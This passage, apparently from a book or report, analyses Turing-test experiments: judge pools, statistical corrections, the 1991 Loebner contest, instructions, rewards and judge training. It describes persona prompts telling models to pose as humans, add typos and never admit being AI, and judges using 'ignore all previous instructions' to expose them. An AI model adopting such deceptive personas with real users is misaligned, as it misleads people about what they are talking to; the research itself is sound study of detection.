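Jones and Bergen suggest that the students did better because they had more in common with the people they were questioning. Two San Diego undergraduates share a campus, a generation and a way of talking, so a student judge can ask about lunch spots or the latest slang and notice at once if the answer sounds wrong. Two strangers on Prolific may have much less in common.

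This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because changing the pool changed the human witnesses as well as the judges. Each participant played both roles, so the judges and human witnesses in each game came from the same pool. If Prolific workers write shorter or stiffer messages than students, every machine will win more often against them, whoever is judging.

The persona may have added to the gap between the pools. It was written as a 19-year-old, close in age to the student witnesses and about 20 years younger than the average worker. Jones and Bergen wonder whether people would have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A slangy teenager might seem less machine-like than a 39-year-old typing in full sentences. But the persona can't be the main reason for the gap, because the basic versions had no persona and also did much better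 with the workers.

The models' instructions differed too. Each prompt included facts that real participants would know, such as the payment in the Prolific contest and the current psychology courses in the student contest. This probably narrowed the gap, if it had any effect, because it gave the machines some of the campus knowledge that students could otherwise have used to expose them.

Converting the win rates into d′ with the √2 rule helps to narrow the explanations. For LLaMa with the persona, d′ was about 0.16 with students and −0.54 with workers. It was lower with workers for all six machines, and a uniform drop of about 0.5 fits all six within sampling error. The value for GPT-4.5 with the persona moved further from 0, whereas all the values would have shrunk towards 0 if the workers had simply been less perceptive. A uniform drop would result if the human witnesses seemed less human,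 relative to the machines, in the Prolific contest than in the student one.

Both remaining explanations predict this. Workers may be less convincing witnesses to anyone, or students may be more convincing to fellow students because they share common ground. An experimenter could separate the two by having students question workers and workers question students. If common ground explains the result, student judges should lose their advantage when the human witness is a stranger from Prolific. If workers are less convincing to anyone, worker judges should do much better when they question students.

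Even if common ground helped the students, it didn't help much. They still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona over a fellow student in 69% of games.

### Different judges for the same conversations

Another way to isolate the judge's effect is to keep the same conversations and change only who reads them. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inverse Turing Bench* with 557 of Jones and Bergen's games, leaving out the shortest conversations. They gave a program both transcripts from each game, and it had to identify the one with the human witness.

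The human judges had been right in 54.6% of these games. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was right in 77.9% of them, GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI-written text, in 89.4%, and GPT-3.5 in 39.9%. With the same imitations, the hidden machines therefore won about 11% of the games when GPTZero was the judge, 45% when people were and 60% when GPT-3.5 was.

The gap in accuracy between judges depends on the machine they are judging. When the hidden model had no persona, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 95.8% of the time and people 68.5%. With the persona, these figures fell to 59.0% and 39.9%. GPTZero's accuracy stayed about the same with and without the persona, so the text still contained strong clues that the other judges missed. But GPTZero was right only 59% of the time about ELIZA, a program unlike the language models it was trained to detect, while Claude Opus 4.6 identified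 ELIZA every time.

The programs had some advantages over people. They read both finished conversations and didn't have to think of questions under time pressure. Hager and colleagues also point out that the best programs are newer than the hidden models and may have been trained on those models' writing. The comparison between people and programs is therefore somewhat uneven, and it doesn't explain why students did better than workers. The same method could be used to study that difference by having students and workers read the same transcripts, so that neither the witnesses nor the prompts could account for it.

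### A second sample from Prolific

For the longer contest, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new people from Prolific and extended the time limit from 5 to 15 minutes. Judges could no longer stop early. Each participant played four rounds, two in each role, and the typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers replaced it with GPT-5, using the same persona. They also tested ELIZA, and LLaMa with the persona.

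GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). Both language models passed, and GPT-5's win rate was above 50% by a borderline significant margin. Even with the extra time, judges could not reliably pick out the real person, which answers the objection that five minutes had been too short.

Two machines faced judges from the Prolific pool in both contests. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's from 27% to 17%. By the test used above, z is about 1.6 for each fall, so either could be due to chance. The longer games may also have helped the judges, although the number of messages in a game made no difference to their accuracy.

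LLaMa's 56% is roughly midway between its 45% with the students and its 65% with the first group of workers, and not significantly different from either. ELIZA did about as badly with the new workers as it had with the students. Knowing only that the judges are Prolific workers is therefore not enough to predict a win rate to within ten points, at least when the time limit also changes.

### Counting judges as well as verdicts

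All the margins of error so far treat each verdict as independent evidence. This is reasonable if every verdict comes from a different person. If a few people each judge the same machine many times, each person's verdicts are not independent, because a judge who mistakes the machine for a human once will probably do so again.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey many patients from a small number of clinics, since patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* gives the standard correction, which carries over to judges:

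effective number of verdicts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of verdicts on a machine and m is the number that each judge gives. ρ (rho), the variance between judges divided by the total variance, measures how much judges differ from one another. It runs from 0, when all judges have the same chance of being fooled, to 1, when each judge gives the same verdict every time.

Suppose 20 judges each play ten games against one machine, and ρ is 0.2. For a machine that wins half its games, this means that individual judges' own rates typically differ from the average by about 22 points. The 200 verdicts are then worth

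200 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) = 200 / 2.8 ≈ 71

separate ones. The margin of error around a 50% win rate grows from about 7 points to about 12.

Correcting for the overlap can change whether the machine passes. If it won 42% of those 200 games, a test that ignored the overlap would find the rate significantly below 50%, and the machine would fail. With an effective number of 71, the difference is no longer significant, and the machine passes. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* warns more generally that ignoring such clusters makes margins of error too narrow.

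With ρ at 0.2, the verdicts of 20 judges carry no more information than 100 independent verdicts, however many games each judge plays. Recruiting 200 judges to play one game each gives 200 independent verdicts. A small panel therefore leaves a lot of uncertainty about how other judges would vote, even after many games.

This problem hardly arises in the pool comparison, because each judge met a particular machine at most once. That makes m and the formula's denominator both 1, so no correction is needed. LLaMa's 108 verdicts from students came from 108 different students, and its z of 3.0 stands. The published procedure doesn't limit how often a human witness could face the same machine, and each person played four games as a witness. An unusually unconvincing witness could therefore lose to the same machine more than once, which would make the true margins slightly wider.

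The correction does matter when the games against different machines are combined, because each judge then contributes about 3.6 verdicts. Without it, the 14-point gap between students and workers over all 1,023 games has a z of 4.3. If ρ is again 0.2, the games carry as much information as about 670 independent ones and z falls to 3.5, so the gap is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

A pool of judges is also a cluster, because its members resemble each other in age, background and reasons for taking part. The formula therefore also applies when estimating how a machine would do against people in general. LLaMa's overall win rate of 56% in the five-minute games is based on 247 verdicts from only two pools, which are too few to estimate ρ properly. A value of 0.05 would mean that pools typically differ from the overall average by about 11 points, roughly as far as these two do. The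 247 verdicts would then give only as much information as about 35 independent ones, with a margin of error of 17 points instead of 6. Reducing that margin substantially would require judges from other pools, since more games with San Diego students and Prolific workers would barely change it.

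## What judges are told about the game

Organisers can change the result of a contest by changing only the instructions given to judges. The instructions can cover whether a machine may be present, how many of the hidden parties are machines, what judges may ask, what question they must answer, and what they gain by being right.

Judges in Jones and Bergen's 2023 online test read a few lines of instructions, which said that their goal was to figure out whether the witness was a human or an AI, that they would send the first message, and that they would learn the answer after each round. They could ask almost anything, but nobody told them the odds that the witness was an AI or paid them for a correct answer.

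### Looking for a woman or looking for a machine

In Turing's first game, the judge questions a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman. The woman can write "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but this won't help her, because the man can write the same. Turing doesn't say whether the judge is told when a machine takes the man's place.

If nobody tells the judge that a machine may be playing, she is still trying to identify the woman. She might ask about clothes or about growing up as a girl, and attribute a strange answer to a man's ignorance of the subject. The machine and the man it replaces then both have to pass as a woman, so their scores are easy to compare. Jones and Bergen see this balance as an advantage, because in the usual test the machine has to deceive while the human witness only has to be honest. They also warn that hiding the possibility of a machine may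 make the test weaker and less adversarial.

An organiser who asks the judge which witness is the machine has to reveal that there is one. Temtsin and colleagues asked this question in their machine games, but in their man–woman games they asked which witness was the woman. The two sets of judges were therefore looking for different things, which makes the comparison between the games harder to interpret. The wording can matter even when judges know about the machine. Zhao and colleagues' participants did better when asked to find the AI than when asked to find the human.

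Knowing that a machine may be present should raise a judge's sensitivity, because it gives the judge a reason to ask questions that a program would answer badly. In a two-party test, it should also make the judge more inclined to say "machine". A judge who never considers a machine accepts every partner as human, however poor the imitation. The psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY in 1972 were in this position, because they did not know that a computer was involved. In a three-party test, general suspicion applies equally to both partners, so only the change in sensitivity should affect the result.

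Interviewers recruiting judges for the first Loebner Prize contest had applicants chat with ELIZA on a laptop, and asked only afterwards whether they had been talking to a human or a computer (Seibel 1992, *Turing Test, Etc*). More than half said a human, although no wires connected the laptop to anything. In Jones and Bergen's two-party tests, judges knew the question from the start and decided ELIZA was human only 22% of the time. This is the difference we would expect if forewarning makes judges harder to fool, but the applicants in 1991 also had far less experience of computers, and Seibel gives no exact count.

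### The first Loebner contest

The contest took place on 8 November 1991 at the Computer Museum in Boston. The psychologist Robert Epstein organised it with a committee that included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and ELIZA's author, Joseph Weizenbaum. The organisers expected judges who could ask anything to expose every program quickly, so they "took great pains to protect the computers" (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009, in *Parsing the Turing Test*).

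The committee used a newspaper advertisement that asked for little more than the ability to type, and picked ten judges with no expertise in computer science. The seven women and three men were between 19 and 48 years old, and included a car mechanic, a hypnotist and a teacher. Discover (1992) explains that the committee chose non-experts because people who had never seen how programs repeat a partner's words and dodge questions could not be sure whether an evasive partner was a machine or just an odd person.

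The rules further protected the programs by restricting judges to a single topic at each terminal. A second rule, quoted in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994), banned "trickery or guile" and told judges to respond naturally, as they would to another person. Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, was one of the referees who enforced these rules. The organisers also told judges that the messages travelled by modem, so that they would not treat transmission errors as clues. They announced that at least two of the hidden parties were human and at least two were machines.

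Six programs and four human witnesses were due to take part, but equipment failures kept out two of the humans. Judges spent about seven minutes at each terminal according to Shieber, and about 13 according to Epstein and colleagues. They then ranked the eight terminals from least to most human, which decided the prize, and drew a line between those they took for machines and those they took for people.

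The two humans finished first and second. Joseph Weintraub's program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won the $1,500 prize, and five of the ten judges called it human. Two judges called a program about relationship problems by Kenneth Colby (PARRY's author) and Peter Colby human, and one said the same of a program that posed as a seven-year-old. Three judges called Cynthia Clay, a human witness who discussed Shakespeare, a machine. At least one of them thought no human could know so much about him.

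The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992) announced that computers had "made history". Five of the ten judges took Weintraub's program for a human, which would meet both the 30% and the 50% pass marks. But the judges were wrong in only eight of their 60 verdicts on programs, a pass rate of 13%, and they called people human in 17 of 20 verdicts. This gives a d′ of about 2.1 and a criterion close to 0, so overall the judges were good at telling programs from people and leaned towards neither answer. Against Weintraub's program alone, their d′ was about 1.0. All these figures are rough because they come from ten judges.

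### Questions the judges could not ask

Weintraub's program often repeated a judge's words with the pronouns changed. In an interview after the contest, Discover congratulated the program and asked how it felt to win. The program began its reply by repeating both sentences in full.

An easy test for this weakness is to type gibberish and see whether it comes back. At the press conference after the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, and Weintraub suggested this test. Shieber pointed out that it would count as trickery and that the referees had discussed it the night before. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which would also have broken the rule.

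The ban should have lowered judges' sensitivity, because it removed the questions on which people and programs differed most. The instruction to respond as if to another person may also have made judges more willing to answer "human". One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, told Seibel that she had assumed her partners were "human until proven computer".

The referees had trouble deciding what counted as natural conversation. Shieber recalls a suggestion to ask whether a judge might say the same thing to a stranger on a plane. If the topic was Washington, DC, asking about marmosets in the city seemed odd, but asking about marmosets in its zoo seemed acceptable. One referee wanted to rule out the zoo question too, because it wasn't strictly about the city. During the contest, someone asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees worried about whether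 the question was still about Shakespeare, she answered "His brooding" and changed the subject back. A program with stock lines about Shakespeare would probably have failed on that question, so a strict reading of the topic rule would have removed another useful test.

Weintraub's choice of topic also protected his program. Whimsical conversation is more a style than a subject, so the topic in effect warned judges to expect nonsense. In one exchange, the program repeated a judge's whole sentence, and the judge asked, "Are you repeating me just for laughs?" But this judge was not among the five who called the program human, so its main weakness could show even without a trick question.

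The audience's verdicts also suggest that the ban was only part of the explanation. About 200 people watched the conversations on large screens, and 77 handed in their own judgements. Only five of them called Weintraub's program human, while ten gave no answer. They had seen the same restricted conversations as the judges, so the text contained enough clues to identify the program. Epstein and colleagues suggest that the audience may have done better because its members, unlike the judges, could talk to each other.

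For the 1992 contest the committee preferred programs with clear subjects. Weintraub entered under the topic "men vs. women" and won again, against two other programs instead of five. He therefore didn't need the whimsical label to beat other programs, though his ranking doesn't show how many judges the program fooled. The topic rule remained in place for a time. Education Week (1993) describes a contest with topics including abortion, cooking and pets, where referees again walked around the room monitoring conversations.

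The organisers lifted the restrictions in 1995, so judges could discuss anything, ask trick questions and type gibberish. Hutchens (1997), in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. The argument about the ban predicts this result, but all the judges in 1995 worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Their expertise may have mattered as much as the new rules, and the two effects can't be separated because there were no lay judges that year.

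### How the announced minimum forced errors

The announcement that at least two parties were human became a problem once only two humans remained. Suppose a judge calls *a* of the real people machines and *b* of the programs human. The judge has then called 2 − *a* + *b* parties human in all. The instructions require this number to be at least 2, so

b ≥ a

A judge who took Clay for a machine therefore had to call at least one program human, but a judge could call a program human without misjudging any person. If all four planned witnesses had been present, a judge could have mistaken two of them for machines without having to call any program human.

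Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors about programs. Epstein replied in a letter to a committee member, Harry Lewis. Two judges, he wrote, had drawn the line after a single terminal in spite of the instructions. Three of the five who passed Weintraub's program had also ranked it above one or both of the humans. And only two judges had mistaken a human for a machine, so the instructions could have forced an error in two cases at most. (This is one fewer than the three judges that both Shieber and Epstein's later account give for Clay.)

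Shieber answered that two forced errors were exactly what he had meant, and that it was hardly reassuring if judges had ignored the instructions. He attributed the high rankings of Weintraub's program to its choice of topic, which excused its nonsense.

The two men therefore largely agree about the size of the effect. Without two forced errors, the pass rate across all six programs falls from 13% to 10%. Epstein's point about the rankings matters more for Weintraub's program, because the minimum applied only to the line and could not have made a judge rank a program above a person.

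The vagueness of "at least two" probably helped Weintraub more than the forced errors did. Of the five judges who took his program for a human, Epstein and colleagues name only two who ranked it above an actual human. The other three ranked both humans above the program but still classed it as human. If the organisers had told them that there were exactly two humans, they would have had to call the program a machine to be consistent with their rankings. By the count in Epstein's letter, this applies to two judges instead of three. Either way, much of the contest's most famous result depended on judges not knowing how many humans there were.

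### What judges believe about the odds

In a two-party test, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should take account of the base rate, the share of hidden partners that are machines. If machines are rare, it takes strong evidence to justify calling a partner one. Under the assumptions used earlier for d′ and c, the best criterion is

c = ln(share of machines / share of people) / d′

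where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to the machine from the earlier worked example, with d′ = 0.8.

| Share of machines | Best c | Says "human" to a person | Says "human" to the machine (pass rate) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.73 | 98% | 91% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 | 65.5% | 34.5% | 65.5% |
| 80% | +1.73 | 9% | 2% | 80% |

The same machine passes 91% of the time with a judge who knows that machines are rare, and 2% of the time with one who knows that they are common. Real judges would probably adjust less, but an organiser could still change the pass rate a lot by announcing different odds. Judges who aren't told the odds may guess them, which can have the same effect. A three-party test avoids the problem because every judge knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine.

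In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, 1,979 participants completed 6,845 games. Often no other person was online, so the site matched a judge with one machine after another. User feedback suggested that these judges had come to expect a machine before the conversation started. The researchers removed 2,104 games, almost a third of the total, because the judge had met only machines in the last three games. They removed 11 more because the judge knew the human witness personally.

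This removed the longest runs but still left far more machine witnesses than human ones. Only 793 of the remaining 4,730 games had a human witness, so the witness was a machine in 83% of them. A judge who knew this could have been right that often by always answering "machine".

The judges called real people human 66% of the time, so they didn't go nearly that far. But Jones and Bergen found that judges generally leaned towards "AI" verdicts. They suggest that judges may have assumed that few people were online, or strongly disliked the idea of being fooled. This leaning lowers the scores of both machines and people, so the best GPT-4 version's 49.7% pass rate might have been higher with a balanced set of partners.

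Because the site revealed the answer after every round, judges could have become more suspicious as they played. The human witnesses' scores don't show this, at least after the exclusions. Judges called people human in 63% of their first games and 66% of all games. However, practice may have hidden some growth in suspicion by making judges better at recognising people.

### Paying judges to be right

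A reward for correct answers should mainly affect sensitivity, by giving judges a reason to ask better questions and read the replies carefully. It should change their bias only if one kind of mistake carries a larger penalty than the other. For example, a judge who loses money for calling a person a machine, but not for calling a machine a person, should answer "human" more often.

Jones and Bergen offered participants no reward in 2023, and thought that some may not have tried hard. Some human witnesses pretended to be an AI for fun. Better motivation might therefore have raised the human witnesses' scores and lowered the machines' scores.

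*The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reports an experiment that compared a "simple" test with an "enhanced" one, using paid judges recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The hidden machine in both tests was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model. In half of the games, it had a persona prompt with instructions to act like a real person, make occasional typing errors and never admit to being an AI.

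In the simple test, a judge chatted with one partner for two minutes and received $0.50 whatever the verdict. The partner was always the machine, but the judge did not know this. In the enhanced test, the judge had five minutes to chat with a person and the machine in two windows. A correct verdict earned both the judge and the human witness a $0.50 bonus on top of the basic $0.50, so the witness had a reason to help. The opening page presented the game as two humans against one bot. Participants read only the instructions for their own role and had to pass a short quiz on them. Rahimov and colleagues thought that reading the instructions for both roles together may have confused the judges in Jones and Bergen's three-party test.

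Judges did much better in the enhanced test. Without the persona prompt, 27 of 29 were right (93%), compared with 28 of 41 (68%) in the simple test. With the prompt, 22 of 31 were right (71%), compared with 18 of 41 (44%). Chance alone would produce a gap as large as either fewer than three times in 100.

The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus, because the researchers also changed the format, the time, the quiz and the witness's role. Even with the bonus, the enhanced test may not have paid better per minute. The simple test took about three and a half minutes including the survey, and the enhanced one about nine, so judges earned roughly 15 cents a minute in the simple test and successful judges earned about 11 in the enhanced one.

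The change of format alone could account for much of the improvement, because any trust that helped the machine in the simple test would have cancelled out in the enhanced one. The size of this effect depends on how often judges in the simple test would have called a real person human, which the test could not measure because none of them met a real person. The table shows the enhanced results predicted from the simple ones with the √2 rule, assuming that only the format changed.

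| Result | Judges right, no persona prompt | Judges right, persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple test | 68% | 44% |
| Enhanced test, predicted if judges would call 73% of people human | 78% | 63% |
| Enhanced test, predicted if judges would call 85% of people human | 86% | 73% |
| Enhanced test, actual | 93% | 71% |

If the judges in the simple test were as trusting as the players of "Human or Not", who called 73% of people human, the bonus and the other changes still have to account for gains of 15 and 8 points. If they would have called 85% of people human, as the Loebner judges did in 1991, the format alone predicts results close enough to the actual ones that chance could explain the difference in groups of about 30 judges. To measure the effect of the bonus, researchers would need to run the enhanced test with and without it and keep everything else the same.

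## What judges look for and whether it can be taught

Even with instructions and rewards, judges must decide what to ask and which parts of a reply to trust. Jones and Bergen studied both choices in their five-minute three-party games by classifying what judges typed to the witnesses and the reasons judges gave for their verdicts. A game could fall into several categories at once.

### Common questions and successful ones

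Judges made small talk in 61% of games, asking witnesses about their day or their job. In half of the games they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked whether the witness was human. In 13% they tested whether the witness knew about its current situation, such as the weather or the game's interface. Only 12% of games included a test of knowledge or reasoning, like the chess and arithmetic questions Turing imagined in 1950.

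Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters or nonsense words, or tried to override the model's instructions with a message like "ignore all previous instructions", though few judges did either. They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that language models learn from a great deal of writing about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so such answers may be easy for them to imitate.

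When judges explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned a witness's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Many could only report a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited how a witness dealt with questions, or that a witness didn't know something any AI would know. Some judges chose ELIZA over a real person because it was sarcastic or unhelpful, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

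Jones and Bergen had earlier classified the questions in 783 games from their 2023 two-party test. Judges tested knowledge and reasoning in 23% of those games, about twice as often as in the later experiment. Questions about human experiences were then among the most successful, along with tests of humour and messages in a language other than English. The two experiments used different formats and machines, so differences between their results may not reflect only change over time. But newer models may well describe human experiences more convincingly, so questions that exposed GPT-4 might no longer expose its successors.

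Judges chose their own questions, so none of these figures shows that a question causes a correct verdict. A judge who thinks of typing nonsense may also be better at reading the replies. In 2023, judges who accused the witness of being an AI often reached a correct verdict, but Jones and Bergen think judges tended to make the accusation after they had already spotted the machine.

The choice of machine may also distort the three-party figures, which average over games against all six machines. Judges picked the real person in 77% of games against ELIZA, whatever they asked. If ELIZA's strange replies provoked strange messages from judges, such messages would look more effective than they are. To find out whether a question works, an experimenter would have to tell randomly chosen judges to ask it.

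In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025) measured how much judges gain from running the conversation themselves. In a two-party test with undergraduates, judges who asked their own questions were right 64% of the time. Another 50 people from the same population each read 50 of the finished transcripts and were right 60% of the time, which was not significantly worse. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.8 for the judges who asked questions and 0.7 for the readers. The readers still saw the answers to someone else's questions, so the result doesn't mean that questions are useless, but it does suggest that the judges made little use of their freedom to follow up on whatever seemed suspicious to them.

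### A test in Finnish

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, asked judges for their reasons after every question, so readers can see which clues misled them. They ran a three-party test in Finnish in May 2026, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine. They recruited participants from a database at Tampere University and raffled four €50 gift cards among them. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment.

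Each participant played two games at once, as the judge in one and the human witness in the other. The judge typed a question and saw the person's answer and the model's answer together, so the judge could not use response speed to tell them apart. The judge then chose which witness they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and wrote a reason. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges asked about five questions on average.

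Segersven and Henttonen wanted to keep their own ideas about human-like writing out of the test, so they asked the model to write its own instructions. It described a Finn aged 18 to 35 chatting casually, with short answers, incomplete sentences, everyday expressions and occasional inconsistency. The researchers added only a requirement to match the length of the human's answer. This removed length as a clue, which may have helped the model.

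They expected the judges to beat chance. Everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal language, and the Finnish that models learn from may contain little of it. To score the verdicts, they used the identification ratio, which sociologists developed for imitation games between groups of people. A verdict with the lowest confidence rating counts as undecided, and the formula is:

identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

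The ratio is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 at chance level and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided:

(17 − 16) / (17 + 16 + 3) = 1/36 ≈ 0.03

This is not significantly different from 0, so the model passed. Judges did no better after single rounds, giving 66 correct, 70 incorrect and 42 undecided verdicts, a ratio of −0.02.

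With only 36 judges, the true ratio for final verdicts could be anywhere from about −0.30 to 0.36. When no verdict is undecided, the ratio is twice the share of correct verdicts minus 1, so this range corresponds to 35% to 68% correct. Jones and Bergen's San Diego students picked the real person 61% of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.22. The Finnish judges may therefore have been as good as the students, or considerably worse.

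Segersven and Henttonen then sorted all 178 rounds by the judge's main reason for the verdict. The third column of the table is derived from their ratios.

| Basis of the verdict | Rounds | Correct minus incorrect | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes or feelings | 73 | +10 | 0.14 |
| Language, such as slang, grammar or typing errors | 58 | −20 | −0.35 |
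| Known or presumed abilities and limits of language models | 24 | +7 | 0.29 |
| Physical surroundings and bodily experience | 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −1 | −0.11 |

Half of the judges relied on language in their first round, and 30 of the 36 did so at some point. The rounds in which judges relied on language account for the poor overall result. In the other 120 rounds, judges gave 16 more correct verdicts than incorrect ones, or 0.13 per round.

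The evidence against language as a clue is strong, since chance would produce so large a difference from the other rounds less than once in 1,000 experiments. The evidence for the better clues is weaker. For the limits of language models, chance would produce a difference this large 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. For signs of a personal self the figure is 4.3%, which would no longer be below the cut-off after correcting for testing five kinds of clue.

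The categories are also somewhat blurred. The two researchers sorted every round separately and agreed on 109 of the 178 (61%), then settled the rest by discussion. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement. This counts as moderate, and another pair of researchers might have obtained somewhat different ratios.

The result for colloquial language depends less on the sorting, because the researchers could count the judges who named it outright. Sixteen judges did so, in 23 rounds, and always took it as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, a ratio of −0.57. In a round that Segersven and Henttonen give as typical, the judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One witness wrote, in colloquial Finnish, that things don't always work out and that's fine. The other recommended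 starting to exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge picked the first witness as the human because of a missing comma and a colloquial verb form, and ignored what the two had said.

Judges chose their clues here too, so these ratios are only correlations. Those who named colloquial language were wrong in 15 of 17 decided rounds. They may have turned to style when the content of the answers didn't help them, which would make the language rounds the hardest ones, but difficulty alone should reduce accuracy to chance, not below it.

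English-speaking judges had made a similar mistake in Jones and Bergen's 2023 test. They often mentioned slang and an informal tone when they called a machine human, but rarely when they called a real person human. A plausible life story was a better sign, since judges often cited one for real people but not for machines.

Bad clues also mislead people outside such contests. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, 786 people worked in small online teams without knowing that some of their teammates were AI agents, and afterwards judged who was human. Their d′ was only 0.12. They suspected teammates who replied quickly or sounded scripted, although these signs had little to do with who was an AI. A computer program identified the AI agents very accurately using other evidence in the conversations. In *Discerning Authorship in Online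 Health Communities* (2026), human-sounding touches in AI-generated advice about diabetes similarly misled readers.

### Feedback, lessons and briefings

If judges go wrong because they trust bad clues, correcting them should help. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 254 native Czech speakers. The researchers had GPT-4o continue passages from many genres, from fiction to blogs, in the same style. Participants saw about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation beside about 100 words of the author's own, and picked the human text. Each participant judged 17 pairs. They were randomly assigned to learn the correct answer after every pair or to learn their results only at the end.

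The group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time and the group without it 55.4%. With feedback, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair and more than doubled over the session. Participants without feedback did not improve. The transcript readers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment, who judged 50 conversations each without learning whether they were right, did not improve either. If the Czech pairs had been three-party games, GPT-4o's win rate would have been about 45% against judges without feedback and 35% against judges with it.

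Nobody told the Czech participants what to look for, but feedback changed the clues they used. Participants who got no feedback expected AI to write in a formal, prepared style full of nouns, and did well mainly when GPT-4o's text fit this expectation. They also tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was human, and their odds of being right were about eight times as high when it was. In the feedback group the odds were only about three times as high, so those participants had partly given up this assumption.

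Feedback also made participants' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Participants without it were right less than half the time when they felt most certain, and several were repeatedly wrong, probably because they stuck to a mistaken rule. In the feedback group, the most confident answers were usually correct. Average confidence was about the same in both groups, so feedback didn't simply make people more cautious.

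The study measured the gain within a single session, so it does not show how much would have remained a week later. Participants also practised only on Czech texts written by GPT-4o, and may have learned to recognise that model's Czech rather than AI writing in general.

Other attempts to teach people have had mixed results. Milička and colleagues summarise a 2021 experiment in which Clark and colleagues gave people a short lesson before they judged news articles, recipes and stories. Some received a list of helpful and misleading clues, some saw labelled examples with explanations, and some compared a labelled pair of texts. All three groups did better, but only the group that saw labelled examples with explanations improved significantly. In another experiment, on job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb hosts, immediate feedback did not help.

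*TURING* (2026), a study of people labelling texts as human or AI-generated, found a learning effect of only 0.1–0.2%. Participants could also justify each verdict by choosing from a list of descriptions, such as monotony or a lack of coherence, but this hardly changed their accuracy. Asking judges to name their clues is therefore unlikely to improve their verdicts unless they also learn which clues work.

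Researchers have had some success teaching people to judge images. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson. The lesson pointed out telltale signs in 50 AI-generated images and 7 real ones, according to Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way*. The analysts' overall accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they rejected fewer real images. Accuracy on real images rose by 14.2 points, so if half of the test images were real, the gain on AI-generated ones was only about 4 points.

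Training judges in a two-party test might have the same effect, because those judges also mistake many real people for machines. If the training corrected only this mistake, the machine would be judged human as often as before, but the people it was imitating would be judged human more often, which would widen the gap between them.

Dawel, George and colleagues (2026) report in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* that teaching people to look for specific flaws in faces has been largely ineffective. They instead train people's overall impressions of a face.

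Organisers can also train judges in the mechanics of a contest without teaching them about machines. Before the first game of the three-party contest described in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), judges practised chatting on two computers at once and went through the steps of giving a verdict. The organisers wanted to keep judges from getting better at the procedure during the contest.

### When the machine avoids a taught clue

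A lesson about clues can stop working as soon as someone changes the machine's prompt. Suppose a judge in a three-party test has learned a single rule, that a witness who makes typing errors is human. If only one witness makes an error, the judge picks that witness. If both do or neither does, the judge guesses. Let *h* be the probability that the person makes an error during the game and *m* the probability that the machine does. If the two are independent, the probability that the judge is right is

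h(1 − m) + ½[hm + (1 − h)(1 − m)] = ½ + (h − m)/2

If people make errors in 40% of games and the machine in 5%, a judge who follows the rule is right 67.5% of the time. If the organiser prompts the machine to make errors in 60% of games, that judge is right only 40% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a judge who never learned the rule and guessed.

In 2023, Jones and Bergen wrote three pairs of GPT-4 prompts that differed only in how many spelling and grammar mistakes they called for.

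| Fewer errors | Pass rate | More errors | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% of 90 games | Few | 24% of 90 games |
| Few | 35% of 57 games | Some | 50% of 854 games |
| Some | 12% of 16 games | Many | 39% of 90 games |

The version with more errors did better each time, although the difference in the first pair could be due to chance and one version in the last pair was tested in only 16 games. In Rathi and colleagues' experiment, transcript readers called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it was prompted to write informally and make mistakes, and 30% of the time when it was prompted only to persuade the judge that it was human. They called real people human 73% of the time. The informal prompt also gave the model a personality, so the mistakes don't explain the whole difference.

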